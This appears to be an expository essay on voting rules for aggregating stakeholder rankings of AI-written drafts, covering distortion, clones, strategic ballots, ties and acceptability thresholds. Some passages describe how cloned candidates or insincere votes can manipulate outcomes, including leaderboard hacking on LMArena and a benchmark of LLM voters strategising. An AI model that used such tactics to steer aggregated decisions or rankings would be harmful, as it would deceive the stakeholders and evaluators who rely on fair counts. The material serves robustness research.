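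In this model, distortion no longer has to grow with the number of candidates. For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². Maximal lotteries, a rule that picks at random with probabilities chosen so that no rival is expected to beat the result, has a distortion of about β/2, or about 2.5 when β = 5. No method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. As β rises, people's answers become more consistent and reveal less about how strongly they hold their preferences, so the possible loss grows.

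Another assumption is that people and candidates are points in a space, and that people prefer closer candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues report that a rule using only rankings can then keep the total distance from people to the chosen candidate within three times the minimum, however many candidates there are. No scoring rule guarantees a fixed limit like this, but Copeland's rule, which counts one-to-one victories, keeps the distance within five times the minimum. This is a reason to prefer one-to-one comparisons when opinions lie along a few dimensions, such as how strict a phone rule should be.

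None of these models describes the pupil well. Giving everyone one unit of value makes a medical need count for no more than someone else's strong taste. The direct remedy is to ask people for some numbers as well as rankings, which is the approach of *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019). According to *Beyond the worst case* (2023), keeping distortion below a fixed limit without using chance requires asking each person more questions as the number of candidates grows, at least in proportion to its logarithm. If each person answers only one question, the lower bound in the proof exceeds 1, and so guarantees some loss, only when there are more than 512 candidates.

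With four candidates, people could score each one, but the organiser would then have to compare one person's scores with another's, which rankings were meant to avoid. Giving the pupil a veto would prevent the worst loss without any scores.

### Copies on the candidate list

The discussion so far assumes a fixed list of candidates. An AI system that writes the list can change the winner by adding near-copies of candidates already on it. Voting theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other.

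Suppose six of ten stakeholders prefer X to Y and four prefer Y to X. The system adds a copy of X, and the six split evenly over which version they like better. Y now wins under plurality with four first places to three for each version of X. Borda is safe from this kind of split but open to another. If the system instead adds a copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y, the ballots are:

| Number of stakeholders | Ballot |
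|---|---|
| 6 | X > Y > copy of Y |
| 4 | Y > copy of Y > X |

X gets 12 points, Y gets 14 and the copy gets 4. Y wins because its four supporters now rank X two places below Y instead of one, while X's six supporters still rank Y only one place below X.

More copies make this worse. With k copies, all ranked below Y in the same order, Y beats X whenever more than 1/(k + 2) of stakeholders support Y. That threshold is a third with one copy and a tenth with eight. Copies can appear without anyone planning them, since a language model asked for ten answers may well return nine versions of its usual one. *Lark* copies high-scoring strategies on purpose, though a model then adapts each copy to a particular group or goal.

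Copying one candidate can also help a different one. In the 23-voter example, C won under Borda by a point. Suppose the system adds a copy of C that every voter considers as good as C, and each candidate in a tie gets half a point. B beats C by 13 votes to 10, so it now gets 13 points against C and another 13 against the copy. B wins with 37 points, and C and its copy have 36.5 each.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found the same effect in simulations using more than 100,000 human comparisons from LMArena, a public site that ranks language models by a method they treat as equivalent to Borda. Adding copies of other models raised a model by up to 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven.

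Conitzer and colleagues think near-identical chatbot responses may be common and want rules to be independent of clones. Adding a near-copy of a response may change which version of it wins, but should not make a different response win. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to reward models and proves that the standard way of fitting them fails this test, because adding a near-copy of one response can noticeably change the scores of others.

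Their remedy is to weight each answer by how different it is from the rest. They represent answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list. In one example, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer leaves the original with a weight of 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together the two have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two answers fall a little, to 0.34 and 0.24.

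Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of the two answers in it. In the 23-voter example, if C and its copy each had half of C's old weight, B's votes against them would again total 13, and C would win.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an answer close enough to an old one changes their method's scores very little. They also tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard fitting, but left the scores of all three topics roughly the same under weighting.

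A test on one prompt with simulated annotators illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often clones cause trouble in practice, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first and treating each group as a single candidate.

Another difficulty with ranked ballots is that the proof relies on people being almost evenly divided between an answer and its near-copy. In the ten-person example, all ten rank the copy below Y. Weighting would not make X win there, because Y would still gain from its ten wins over the copy, even at half weight. Allowing ties works better. If everyone ranks Y and its copy as equal, and each gets half the combined points for the two places they share, X wins with 12 points to 9 for each version of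 Y.

Some Condorcet methods don't need this repair. X beats every version of Y by six votes to four, however many versions there are. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, and Split Cycle are both independent of clones. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects the candidates that are then unbeaten. When a language model writes the list, near-copies are likely to be routine, so clone independence is a stronger reason to look beyond Borda than its occasional failure to elect a Condorcet winner.

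No voting rule can choose a draft that isn't among the candidates. If the system never drafts a ban with a medical exception, stakeholders can't rank one, so they should be able to add their own drafts.

### Ballots that misreport preferences

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, that voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem applies to every rule that picks exactly one winner from the ballots without using chance, and under which at least three candidates can win. The only exception is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

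Under Borda, people who vote strategically usually rank a strong rival to their favorite last. Suppose the school's AI system adds a fourth draft, W, which allows phones even in exams and which everybody likes least.

| Stakeholder | Honest ballot | Insincere ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | X > Y > Z > W | X > W > Z > Y |
| Parent | Y > X > Z > W | Y > W > Z > X |
| Pupil | Z > Y > X > W | Z > W > X > Y |

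If all three are honest, Y wins with 7 points to 6 for X, 5 for Z and none for W. If only the teacher submits the insincere ballot, Y falls to 5 and the teacher's favourite, X, wins with 6. But the parent and the pupil can reason the same way. If all three submit their insincere ballots, W, the draft that everyone considers the worst, wins with 6 points.

Minimax can also be manipulated, but the teacher has less to gain here. If everyone votes honestly, minimax elects Y, the teacher's second choice. The teacher's insincere ballot creates a cycle in which X, Y and Z each lose to one of the others by one vote, so all three tie. The teacher then has an equal chance of getting their first, second or third choice, instead of being sure of their second.

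Jean-Charles de Borda knew of the weakness and called his method "intended for only honest men" (quoted in Holliday and colleagues). The theorem shows only that manipulation is sometimes possible, so Holliday and colleagues measured how easily a voter can learn to manipulate an election. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's true preferences and limited information about the election, such as how many first-place votes each candidate had or who won each one-to-one comparison. It then chose a ballot, and the researchers measured how much better or worse the voter did than by voting honestly.

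Borda was very easy to manipulate. The networks could gain by voting dishonestly even when they knew only who would win each one-to-one comparison, and smaller networks could learn to do this under Borda than under some other rules. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. When voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks gained nothing by manipulating either rule. Instant runoff was also hard to manipulate with limited information, although a voter who knew every ballot could often exploit it. The experiment had one manipulator at a time among otherwise honest voters, so it doesn't show what happens when everyone votes strategically.

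Networks trained for one task may behave differently from the language models that now vote on people's behalf. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing this, made up of 600 small elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. The model plays one voter and receives that voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. In half the elections, at least one insincere ballot would get the voter a better result, and in the other half none would. A program checks every ballot the model could have submitted (at most 120), so nobody needs to judge the model's explanation.

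Each election comes with four versions of the instructions. One asks for an honest vote, one asks for the best possible result, one stresses the civic value of honesty, and one tells the model it is an expert in voting theory. Testing the four planned models would give 9,600 responses. The paper has no results for language models yet, only reference values for simple strategies. Honest voting never improves the result, by definition, while a randomly chosen ballot improves it in 22% of the elections where a better result is possible.

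Under Borda, 12.8% of the possible lies work, the lowest share among the five rules. This matters only to a voter who lies at random, so it doesn't show that Borda resists manipulation. A voter who checks every ballot always finds a lie that works, because the percentage covers only manipulable elections. Under Borda that voter gains 1.3 places on average, as much as under any other rule in the benchmark. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also picked equal numbers of manipulable and non-manipulable elections, so the benchmark can't show how often voters get the chance to manipulate.

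Some related evidence comes from matching, where people or agents rank possible partners. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about everyone's preferences. Agents that misreported their preferences got better partners under the Boston mechanism, a simple procedure that gives priority to first choices, but were often worse off under a more complicated one. Borda's arithmetic is also simple, so it would be unwise to assume that language models won't see how to gain by misreporting. Fleisig and colleagues also found that adding insincere votes to the LMArena data, up to about a tenth of the total, raised models by as many as 20 places.

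*Lark* claims that its weighted Borda count is robust to strategic manipulation but does not test this, and all this evidence suggests the opposite. A better defence is that the system simulates its stakeholders, so no voter has a reason to lie. However, whoever writes the stakeholders' descriptions or sets their weights may still have a reason to manipulate the result.

Organisers can reduce dishonest voting by using Minimax or Split Cycle, or by keeping ballots secret until voting closes, although Conitzer and colleagues warn that one often cannot guarantee that voters will stay unaware of each other's preferences. A larger panel helps because one ballot almost never decides a vote among thousands. Organisers can also draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Nobody then gains by lying, but a draft that only one voter ranked first might win.

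The choice of voting rule matters most when a panel is small and its members want different things, and Borda is a poor choice in that case. A larger panel helps protect against a manipulator with one vote, but not against someone who votes many times under different names, a risk that Conitzer and colleagues raise for online voting. A site where AI agents vote for their users would have to check that each agent represents a different person, because extra agents cost almost nothing to create.

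## How should ties and indifference be counted?

Most counting rules assume that rankings have no ties, but people often tie AI outputs when they rank them. The fourteen people who ranked CoVal's four responses about eating beef also ranked the responses to three other prompts: a question about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, a question about how to keep women out of an engineering forum, and a request for a dating-game scene in which the villain uses a racial slur.

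| Prompt | Personal ballots with a tie | Ballots for the world with a tie | All four tied (personal / world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 0 / 0 |
| Immigration | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 0 / 0 |
| Forum | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 3 / 4 |
| Slur | 10 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 1 / 3 |

That makes 30 of 56 personal ballots and 34 of 56 ballots for the world. Three people never tied anything. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a rate for the whole data set, but anyone counting such ballots has to decide how to handle ties. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) turns CoVal's personal rankings into Borda scores for 319 small elections.

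Ties are much rarer in public elections, where the rules usually forbid them. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, found that 899 of the 206,117 ballots (0.4%) in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election made sense as rankings with ties. Such ballots were more common in lower-income precincts, so rejecting them affects voters there more often. Requiring strict rankings also forces indifferent people to make up an order, which is then counted as a real preference.

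### What a tie can mean

A stakeholder who ties two candidates may find them equally good or equally bad. One CoVal participant tied responses A and B on beef because they seemed similar enough to have the same effect on the world. All three people who tied the four forum responses on their personal ballots had flagged every one as unacceptable.

Other ties occur because a person can't compare the candidates. On the ballot for the world, one participant tied the forum responses because they did not know which was better. Slightly improving one candidate can help distinguish this from indifference. An indifferent person should then prefer the improved version, while a person who couldn't compare the two may still be unable to.

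Some participants leave questions unanswered. In Nayebi and Ruhe's release-planning study, only 14 of the 22 students in the second round answered every question, and the published rankings leave out the other eight.

Finally, a stakeholder may have no stake in the result, but the CoVal data give little support for reading a fully tied ballot this way. Participants also rated how important it was to answer each prompt well. Everyone who tied all four responses to a prompt rated it somewhat or very important, and the two people who called the beef question unimportant both ranked the responses without a tie. It is safer to ask about stakes separately. Nayebi and Ruhe's planning method does this by giving each stakeholder a weight from 1 to 9, or 0 for someone whose views should not count.

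A ballot could easily offer "equally good", "can't judge" and "doesn't affect me" as separate answers. If it offers only an equals sign, the organiser has to guess which of the three the stakeholder meant.

### How much a tied ballot counts

On the dissatisfaction ballots in the release-planning study, Student 10 tied Plans 1 and 3 for first, followed by Plan 2 and then Plan 4. Under full credit, Plans 1 and 3 each get the points for first place. Under split credit, they share the points for the places they occupy, which here are first and second.

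| Convention | Plurality points for Plans 1, 2, 3, 4 | Borda points for Plans 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 3, 0 |
| Split credit | ½, 0, ½, 0 | 2½, 1, 2½, 0 |

Another convention, mid-rank, gives tied candidates the average of the ranks they occupy, so Plans 1 and 3 each get rank 1.5. Under Borda, this gives the same result as splitting the points, because the steps between ranks are equal. The two conventions differ under rules that count places directly, because a rank of 1.5 does not count as a first place.

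Split credit gives every stakeholder the same total of 1 point under plurality and 6 under Borda with four candidates. With full credit, ties can raise that total. Student 9, who tied all four plans, gives 4 points under plurality and 12 under Borda. But this ballot raises all four plans equally, and only the differences between their scores affect the result, so the winner under any scoring rule is the same whether one counts the ballot in full, splits it or drops it.

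Student 10 does affect the result. Under plurality with full credit, this ballot puts Plans 1 and 3 each one point ahead of Plans 2 and 4, creating four one-point leads, while a student who ranks a single plan first creates only three. Under split credit, Student 10's four leads shrink to half a point each. Organisers will prefer splitting if they think of a vote as a fixed amount to share out, and full credit if they think of it as a separate judgement on each candidate.

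### When the convention decides the winner

Wholly tied ballots matter when a rule has a threshold. Suppose a school keeps its phone rule unless a new draft gets two-thirds support from a panel of 20. Twelve members prefer the draft, five prefer the current rule and three are indifferent. The draft has the support of 60% of the panel but 71% of those with a preference, so it passes only if the school excludes the three indifferent members from the total.

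The same thing happens in the release-planning study under Bucklin, which adds lower places until some candidate has a majority. If half the ballots are enough for a majority, the 20 dissatisfaction ballots give these results:

| Treatment of ties | First places for Plan 1 | Needed | Top two places, Plan 1 v. Plan 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 10 | 10 | not needed | Plan 1 |
| Split credit | 8.75 | 10 | 11.5 v. 12.5 | Plan 2 |
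| Mid-rank | 8 | 10 | 11 v. 12 | Plan 2 |
| Full credit, Student 9 dropped | 9 | 9.5 | 11 v. 12 | Plan 2 |

Plan 1 wins only if Student 9, who ranked all four plans equally, counts as one of its supporters. Student 9 may have been indifferent or may have skipped the question. They ranked the plans for satisfaction without ties, so they could evidently tell them apart.

If the threshold is more than half, Plan 2 wins under all four treatments, but that threshold doesn't remove the problem in general. With 21 stakeholders, a candidate with 11 first places has a majority. If one of the 11 comes from a wholly tied ballot, dropping that ballot leaves 10 of 20, which is only half.

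Full credit does worse on the CoVal forum prompt. On the personal ballots, B, C and D are each the outright favourite of three people, and two more people tie all three for first. The three wholly tied ballots bring B, C and D to eight first places each out of 14. Under Bucklin with full credit, all three then have a majority, but at least four of the eight people counted in each majority had rejected every response. Without the wholly tied ballots, B, C and D each have five first places out of 11, which is not a majority, so second places are counted too. D then wins because all 11 people have it in their top two.

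Borda is less sensitive. In the release-planning study, Plan 1 leads Plan 2 by 2 points under full credit and by 1.5 under mid-rank, and dropping Student 9's ballot changes neither lead. But if the organiser rejects both tied ballots as invalid, Plans 1 and 2 have 32 points each, because this also removes Student 10's ballot, which ranks Plan 1 above Plan 2.

### Which convention suits which rule

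All of these conventions can satisfy reinforcement, Young's requirement about pooled ballots, because each still adds up points, so reinforcement doesn't help choose between them. Other requirements do narrow the choice, but the result depends on the voting rule. They favour mid-rank for Borda and full credit for instant runoff.

Suppose the teacher ranks drafts X and Y equal, both above Z, and the pupil ranks Z first, with X and Y tied below it. The two ballots are exact opposites, so they should cancel out under Borda.

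| Convention | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mid-rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One point per candidate ranked below | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only mid-rank gives a draw. With m candidates, a candidate's mid-rank score on one ballot is

(m − 1)/2 + (number ranked below it − number ranked above it)/2

so whatever a candidate gains on one ballot, it loses on the opposite one. Full credit favours candidates that share a rank, and counting only the candidates ranked below penalises them.

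Voting theorists call the underlying requirement cancellation, which means that all candidates should tie if every one-to-one comparison is a draw. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) lists it among the conditions by which Young characterised Borda for strict rankings. The others are neutrality, consistency (a form of reinforcement) and faithfulness, which means that with a single voter the result matches that voter's ranking. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists results by Debord and Marchant that extend this characterisation to much more general kinds of preference, and a result by Duggan for rankings with ties, in which different conditions lead to a different version of Borda. Cancellation seems the better guide for a panel of stakeholders, since it is hard to explain to two people with exactly opposite views why one of them won.

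For instant runoff, which eliminates candidates one at a time, Delemazure and Peters argue for full credit. Split credit has been the more usual choice. The John Muir Trust, a conservation charity, and the London Mathematical Society have used it since the late 1990s, in a version of the rule that elects several people. Its appeal is that everyone has exactly one vote in each round, but it can let a copy of one candidate change the winner. These fifteen ballots give the same scores as one of Delemazure and Peters' counterexamples:

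| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 9 | A = C = copy of C > B |
| 4 | B > A > C = copy of C |
| 2 | C = copy of C > A > B |

When C's copy is included, split credit gives A only a third of a point from each of the nine voters. A has 3 points and every other candidate has 4, so A is eliminated first, and C or its copy then wins. Without the copy, the nine voters give A half a point each, so A has 4.5 points to B's 4. B is eliminated, its four supporters move to A, and A beats C. Under full credit, A wins with or without the copy. This matters for AI-generated candidates because people will often tie two nearly identical answers.

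Split credit can also defeat a candidate that a majority ranks first. In another example, 19 of 37 voters rank A first, but each ties it with B, C or both. Splitting their credit leaves A with the fewest points, so it is eliminated first. B and C are eliminated next, and D wins, although none of the 19 ranked it first. Full credit elects A. Delemazure and Peters prove that, with at least four candidates, full credit is the only convention for instant runoff that has two properties. It is independent of clones, and when a majority all rank the same candidate first, alone or tied, it elects a candidate that at least one of them ranks first. The proof covers a broad class of rules that eliminate the lowest scorer in each round. It does not apply to Borda, which does not eliminate candidates.

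They also compared the two conventions on real and simulated elections, after turning strict rankings into rankings with ties. Winners under full credit consistently had higher average Borda scores, measured on the original rankings, than winners under split credit. On most data sets, both conventions chose candidates with higher Borda scores than instant runoff did on the strict rankings, probably because ties let the count include candidates just below the top. One of their methods for creating ties joined neighbouring candidates at random, which may not match how people tie AI outputs. In 22 of the 30 personal ballots with ties from CoVal, all the ties are below first place. Such ties affect Borda scores immediately, but they affect instant runoff only after higher-ranked candidates are eliminated.

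### Unfinished rankings

When a stakeholder ranks only a few candidates, the unranked ones are usually assumed to tie below all the ranked ones. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) includes this assumption in its definition. Borda scoring must still assign points to the unranked candidates, and *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) considers giving each of them either zero or the average of the remaining points. An organiser can also reduce the points for the ranked candidates, so that a shorter ballot counts for less.

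These choices change the result in the election with the extra draft W, where the teacher's honest ballot was X > Y > Z > W and Y beat X by 7 points to 6. Suppose the teacher now ranks only X and stops, while the parent and the pupil vote honestly as before:

| Points from the teacher's ballot | X | Y | Z | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for X, 0 for the others | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | X |
| 3 for X, 1 for each of the others | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | X and Y tie |
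| 1 for X, 0 for the others | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Y |

The teacher's honest ballot puts X only one point ahead of Y. Stopping early increases the lead to three points under the scheme in the first row and to two under averaging, so both reward a teacher who pretends to have no further preferences. Shrinking the points removes the reward but weakens the ballot of someone who honestly has no view on the rest. For a small panel whose members want different things, shrinking seems the safest. In a large survey where nobody has much reason to vote strategically, averaging is fairer to people who ran out of time.

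Methods that compare candidates in pairs, such as Copeland's rule, don't need a points scheme. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) notes that they can treat the unranked candidates as tied at the bottom. This still assumes that the stakeholder prefers every ranked draft to the unranked ones and is indifferent among the rest, which is reasonable if they read all the drafts and stopped caring after the third, but wrong if they only read three.

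*Voting with Partial Orders* distinguishes missing comparisons from ties. In its example, a phone user prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, prefers Gmail to Yahoo, and cannot compare Uber with anything. Treating Uber as tied with Instagram would place it above TikTok, and treating it as tied with TikTok would place it below Instagram, but the user expressed neither preference. A plurality-style rule that gives a point to every app with nothing ranked above it gives Uber and Instagram one point each. A Borda-style rule that gives each app a point for every app ranked below it gives Instagram two points and both Uber and TikTok none.

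If each app's score is the number of apps ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, Instagram scores 2, Gmail 1, Facebook and Uber 0, Yahoo −1 and TikTok −2. Comparisons the user never made don't affect Uber's score. This method uses the mid-rank idea again, and it seems the best default for stakeholders who have read only some of the candidates.

### When the result itself is a tie

Some ties will remain however carefully the rankings are counted. If one of two people prefers draft X to draft Y and the other prefers Y to X, a rule that treats both people and both drafts equally gives no basis for choosing. To get a single winner, the organiser has to use chance, favour one person or draft, or gather more information.

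Drawing lots treats everyone alike and suits a choice between drafts that the panel likes about equally. The organiser should carry out the draw in public or fix its random seed beforehand, so that nobody can repeat it until a preferred draft wins. A fixed order is simpler and gives the same result every time, but it favours whatever comes first. If the order is the one in which the AI system wrote its answers, the system slightly influences every close vote. Keeping the current rule in a tie also favours one option, though the drawbacks of changing the rule may justify this.

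A second counting rule can break a tie using information already on the ballots, but the choice of that rule can decide the winner. Among the six managers in the release-planning study, Plans 2 and 3 tie under Borda. They also tie in a one-to-one vote, with three managers preferring each plan. Comparing first and then second places favours Plan 3, while comparing last places favours Plan 2. An organiser who picks the second rule after seeing the ballots can therefore choose which plan wins.

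Ties can also arise during a count. With full credit, instant runoff on all 20 dissatisfaction ballots starts with Plans 2 and 3 tied for elimination at four first places each. If Plan 3 is eliminated, Plan 1 wins easily. If Plan 2 is eliminated, Plans 1 and 3 tie in the final, with nine people preferring each and two ranking them equal. Delemazure and Peters follow every possible order of elimination and declare all the resulting winners. This method, called parallel-universe tie-breaking, returns both Plans 1 and 3 here. Split credit avoids the tie for elimination because Plan 3 has 2.75 points to Plan 2's 3.25, so it is eliminated first.

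Asking again is more practical with AI outputs than in public elections, since the system can write a new draft that combines the tied ones. The organiser should set the number of rounds in advance, because otherwise they could keep asking until they get the result they want. Asking again also makes sense when a tie shows that the list of responses is poor. On the forum prompt, plurality ties B, C and D, and either counting second places or using Borda would break the tie in favour of D. But all four responses help to keep women out, which several participants objected to. The list did not include a refusal, so breaking the tie only determines which way of complying the user receives.

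## What should happen to outputs that some stakeholders find unacceptable?

Ranking a candidate last shows only that the stakeholder prefers every other candidate on the list. A stakeholder may rank a good AI-written draft last because the others are better, or an intolerable one first because the others are worse. In the school example, the pupil ranks Z (no change) first, Y (phones away during lessons) second and X (the ban) last. The pupil could give this ranking out of a mild dislike of the ban or because of a medical need for a phone.

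To separate these cases, the ballot needs an acceptability threshold, a line below which the stakeholder rejects every candidate. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, write the line as a vertical bar, so the pupil's ballot becomes Z > Y | X. They stress that neither the ranking nor the line can be worked out from the other. They also assume that people rank everything they accept above everything they reject. CoVal's separate flags allow contradictions, such as the participant who flagged a response and then ranked it second for the world. A form prevents such contradictions if it asks people to draw the line through their own ranking.

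People also need to know what they are comparing the candidates with. In *Fallback Bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) let each person include "impasse" in their ranking, and anything ranked below it is worse for that person than no agreement. This gives the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates a definite meaning, provided everyone knows what will happen if there is no agreement.

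### Working down the rankings

In fallback bargaining, everyone starts with their first choice and then adds their second, third and so on, all at the same pace, until some candidate is on everyone's list. Anyone who has included impasse, meaning no agreement, in their ranking stops adding candidates when they reach it. If everyone has stopped and no candidate is on every list, the outcome is impasse.

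Suppose the teacher and the parent both submit X > Y | Z, and the pupil submits Z > Y | X. Their first choices don't all match, but once second choices are added, all three have Y on their lists. Y therefore wins, even though two of the three people rank X first. Brams and Kilgour point out that the procedure can pass over a majority's first choice because it makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) note that it is also called the "Rawlsian arbitration rule", after John Rawls, the philosopher who judged institutions by how the worst-off fare.

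Now suppose the pupil claims to accept only Z. This causes an impasse, and if the school then keeps its current rule, Z, the pupil gets what they wanted. Brams and Kilgour expect the risk of an outcome that is worst for everyone to deter many people from making false claims, especially when they know little about each other's preferences. That risk would not deter this pupil, or anyone else who likes the default best, because they can get it by rejecting everything else.

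Brams and Sanver propose two rules that need only a majority. Under one of them, preference approval voting, people rank all the candidates and draw a line between those they approve of and those they don't. If no candidate or only one has majority approval, the candidate with the most approvals wins. If several have majority approval, the winner is the one that beats each of the others in a one-to-one vote. If none does because they beat one another in a cycle, the one with the most approvals among them wins.

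In the school, two people accept X, three accept Y and one accepts Z. X and Y both have majority approval, and X beats Y by two votes to one. So X wins, although the pupil rejects it and nobody rejects Y. Brams and Sanver use a similar example to prove that a unanimously accepted candidate can lose. They defend this result because such a candidate may be bland and try to appease everybody, and they want elections to reward politicians with coherent positions. That argument is weak for choosing a phone rule, because drafts don't campaign and a slightly dull rule does less damage than one the pupil can't live with.

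Their second rule, fallback voting, takes less work because people rank only the candidates they accept. It counts these rankings as Bucklin does, and if no candidate reaches a majority, the one accepted by the most people wins. In the school, X wins immediately with two of the three first places. Kamwa later found in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences* that the two rules satisfy and fail the same criteria. Neither elects a candidate when everyone prefers another, which can happen when only acceptances are counted.

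Under both rules, people can gain by misreporting where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Suppose the teacher submits X > Y | Z, the parent Y > X | Z and the pupil Z | Y > X. Two people accept X and two accept Y, and Y wins under preference approval voting because the parent and the pupil prefer it to X. If the teacher pretends to reject Y, X is the only output that a majority accepts, so the teacher's favourite wins.

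### How large must an objecting group be?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* addresses which candidates a group should allow at all, before choosing among them. Its rules are based on three reasons for excluding a candidate: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or another candidate is clearly better. Below, n is the number of people and s(c) is the number who accept candidate c.

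The approval threshold excludes c if s(c) is below a fixed share of n, such as half. Adding or removing other candidates never changes whether c is excluded, because the rule considers each candidate separately. The paper proves that threshold rules are the only ones that have this property, treat all people alike, treat candidates alike when everyone values them equally, and never exclude a candidate because more people accept it. But a threshold treats scattered objections the same as objections from a group whose members all consider c the worst option.

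The disapproval veto core is meant to protect such groups. It builds on work from 1981 by the economist Hervé Moulin, in which a fifth of the people can exclude the fifth of the candidates they like least. A group S blocks c if

- every member of S rejects c, and
- the share of candidates that every member prefers to c is greater than 1 − |S|/n, where |S| is the size of the group.

Under the second condition, the smaller a group is, the more alternatives its members must agree are better than c in order to block it. A small group has to agree that nearly all of them are better. People who accept c can't help to block it, however low they rank it.

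This rule can allow candidates that most people reject. Suppose 12 of 20 people reject all four drafts, and their rankings are split evenly among A > B > C > D, B > C > D > A, C > D > A > B and D > A > B > C, with three people submitting each. The other eight accept everything. Only three people rank D last, and blocking it on that basis would take more than five. No other group agrees on enough drafts that are better than D to block it, so D passes. The other three drafts also pass for the same reason, although only eight people accept each one.

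The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by comparing the group with the number of people who accept c. The group blocks c if every member rejects it and

|S| / s(c) > 1 − (share of candidates that every member prefers to c)

If more people reject c than accept it, the left side is above 1 and c is excluded, whatever the rankings. The change gives small groups very little extra power. The table shows the largest share of the list that a group can be sure of excluding when there are 100 people in all. The middle column shows the results of a cruder fix, which doubles everyone's veto power.

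| Size of group | Disapproval veto core | Doubled veto power | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 40 | 40% | 80% | 67% |

The disapproval Smith set compares candidates two at a time. In a comparison of c with d, c gets a vote from everyone who accepts c and rejects d, and from everyone who rejects both but prefers c. People who accept both have no vote. The rule keeps c only if c can reach every other candidate through a chain of wins and ties. A candidate that everyone accepts defeats every candidate that anyone rejects, so if any candidates are unanimously accepted, only those remain.

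### Four objections among twenty people

In Nayebi and Ruhe's release-planning study, four of the 20 stakeholders ranked Plan 1 last on the dissatisfaction ballots. Suppose these four reject Plan 1, and everyone accepts the other three plans.

| Rule | Test for Plan 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single veto | 4 people reject it | Out |
| Majority threshold | 16 accept it, and 10 are enough | Stays |
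| Disapproval veto core | Share preferred is 0.75, and blocking takes more than 0.80 | Stays |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 4/16 is 0.25, and blocking takes more than 0.25 | Stays |
| Disapproval Smith set | Loses 4–0 to each of the other plans | Out |

Whether to remove Plan 1 matters because it wins under plurality and Borda if it stays. The eight people who ranked it alone at the top all ranked Plan 2 next, so without Plan 1, Plan 2 has 11 outright first places. Plan 2 also then wins under Borda, with 27 points to 20 for Plan 3 and 13 for Plan 4 (tied plans share points). Twelve people would have preferred Plan 1, but they all accept Plan 2, which is almost identical, so removing Plan 1 seems right here. Removal would be harder to justify if those 12 found Plan 2 barely tolerable, but the Smith set would still remove Plan 1 because it ignores how people rank the plans they accept.

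Plan 1 narrowly stays in the approval-weighted core. It would be removed if a fifth person ranked it last and rejected it. Under the disapproval veto core, it would be removed only if a sixth person did the same.

The number of plans on the list also affects whether a minority can block one. If the optimiser had returned a fifth plan that the four objectors also preferred to Plan 1, the approval-weighted core would exclude Plan 1, even though nobody's opinion of it had changed. With a sixth such plan, the disapproval veto core would exclude it too. Adding near-copies of a rejected plan can instead protect it. Suppose six people rank Plan 1 last and reject it, which is enough to block it under both rules. The system then adds a copy of Plan 1 that the six like slightly less than the original. They now prefer only three of the five plans to the original, so the disapproval veto core excludes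 the copy but keeps the original. With two such copies, the original would also survive under the approval-weighted core. An AI system that writes the list can therefore unintentionally strengthen or weaken a minority's veto, and organisers who use either core should merge near-identical candidates first.

### The rules on real ballots

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* also tests these rules on CoVal. The researchers counted flagged responses as rejected and all others as accepted. Their 319 cases exclude prompts for which nobody rejected a response.

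In 52 of the 319 cases, the disapproval veto core passed a response that fewer than half the participants accepted. The majority threshold never passes such a response, but in 50 cases it passed one that the veto core would have blocked. With four responses and consistent ballots, the veto core blocks a response that the majority threshold passes only when more than a quarter of the participants, but no more than half, reject it and rank it below the other three. A typical CoVal prompt has about 17 participants, so at least five of them would have to do this.

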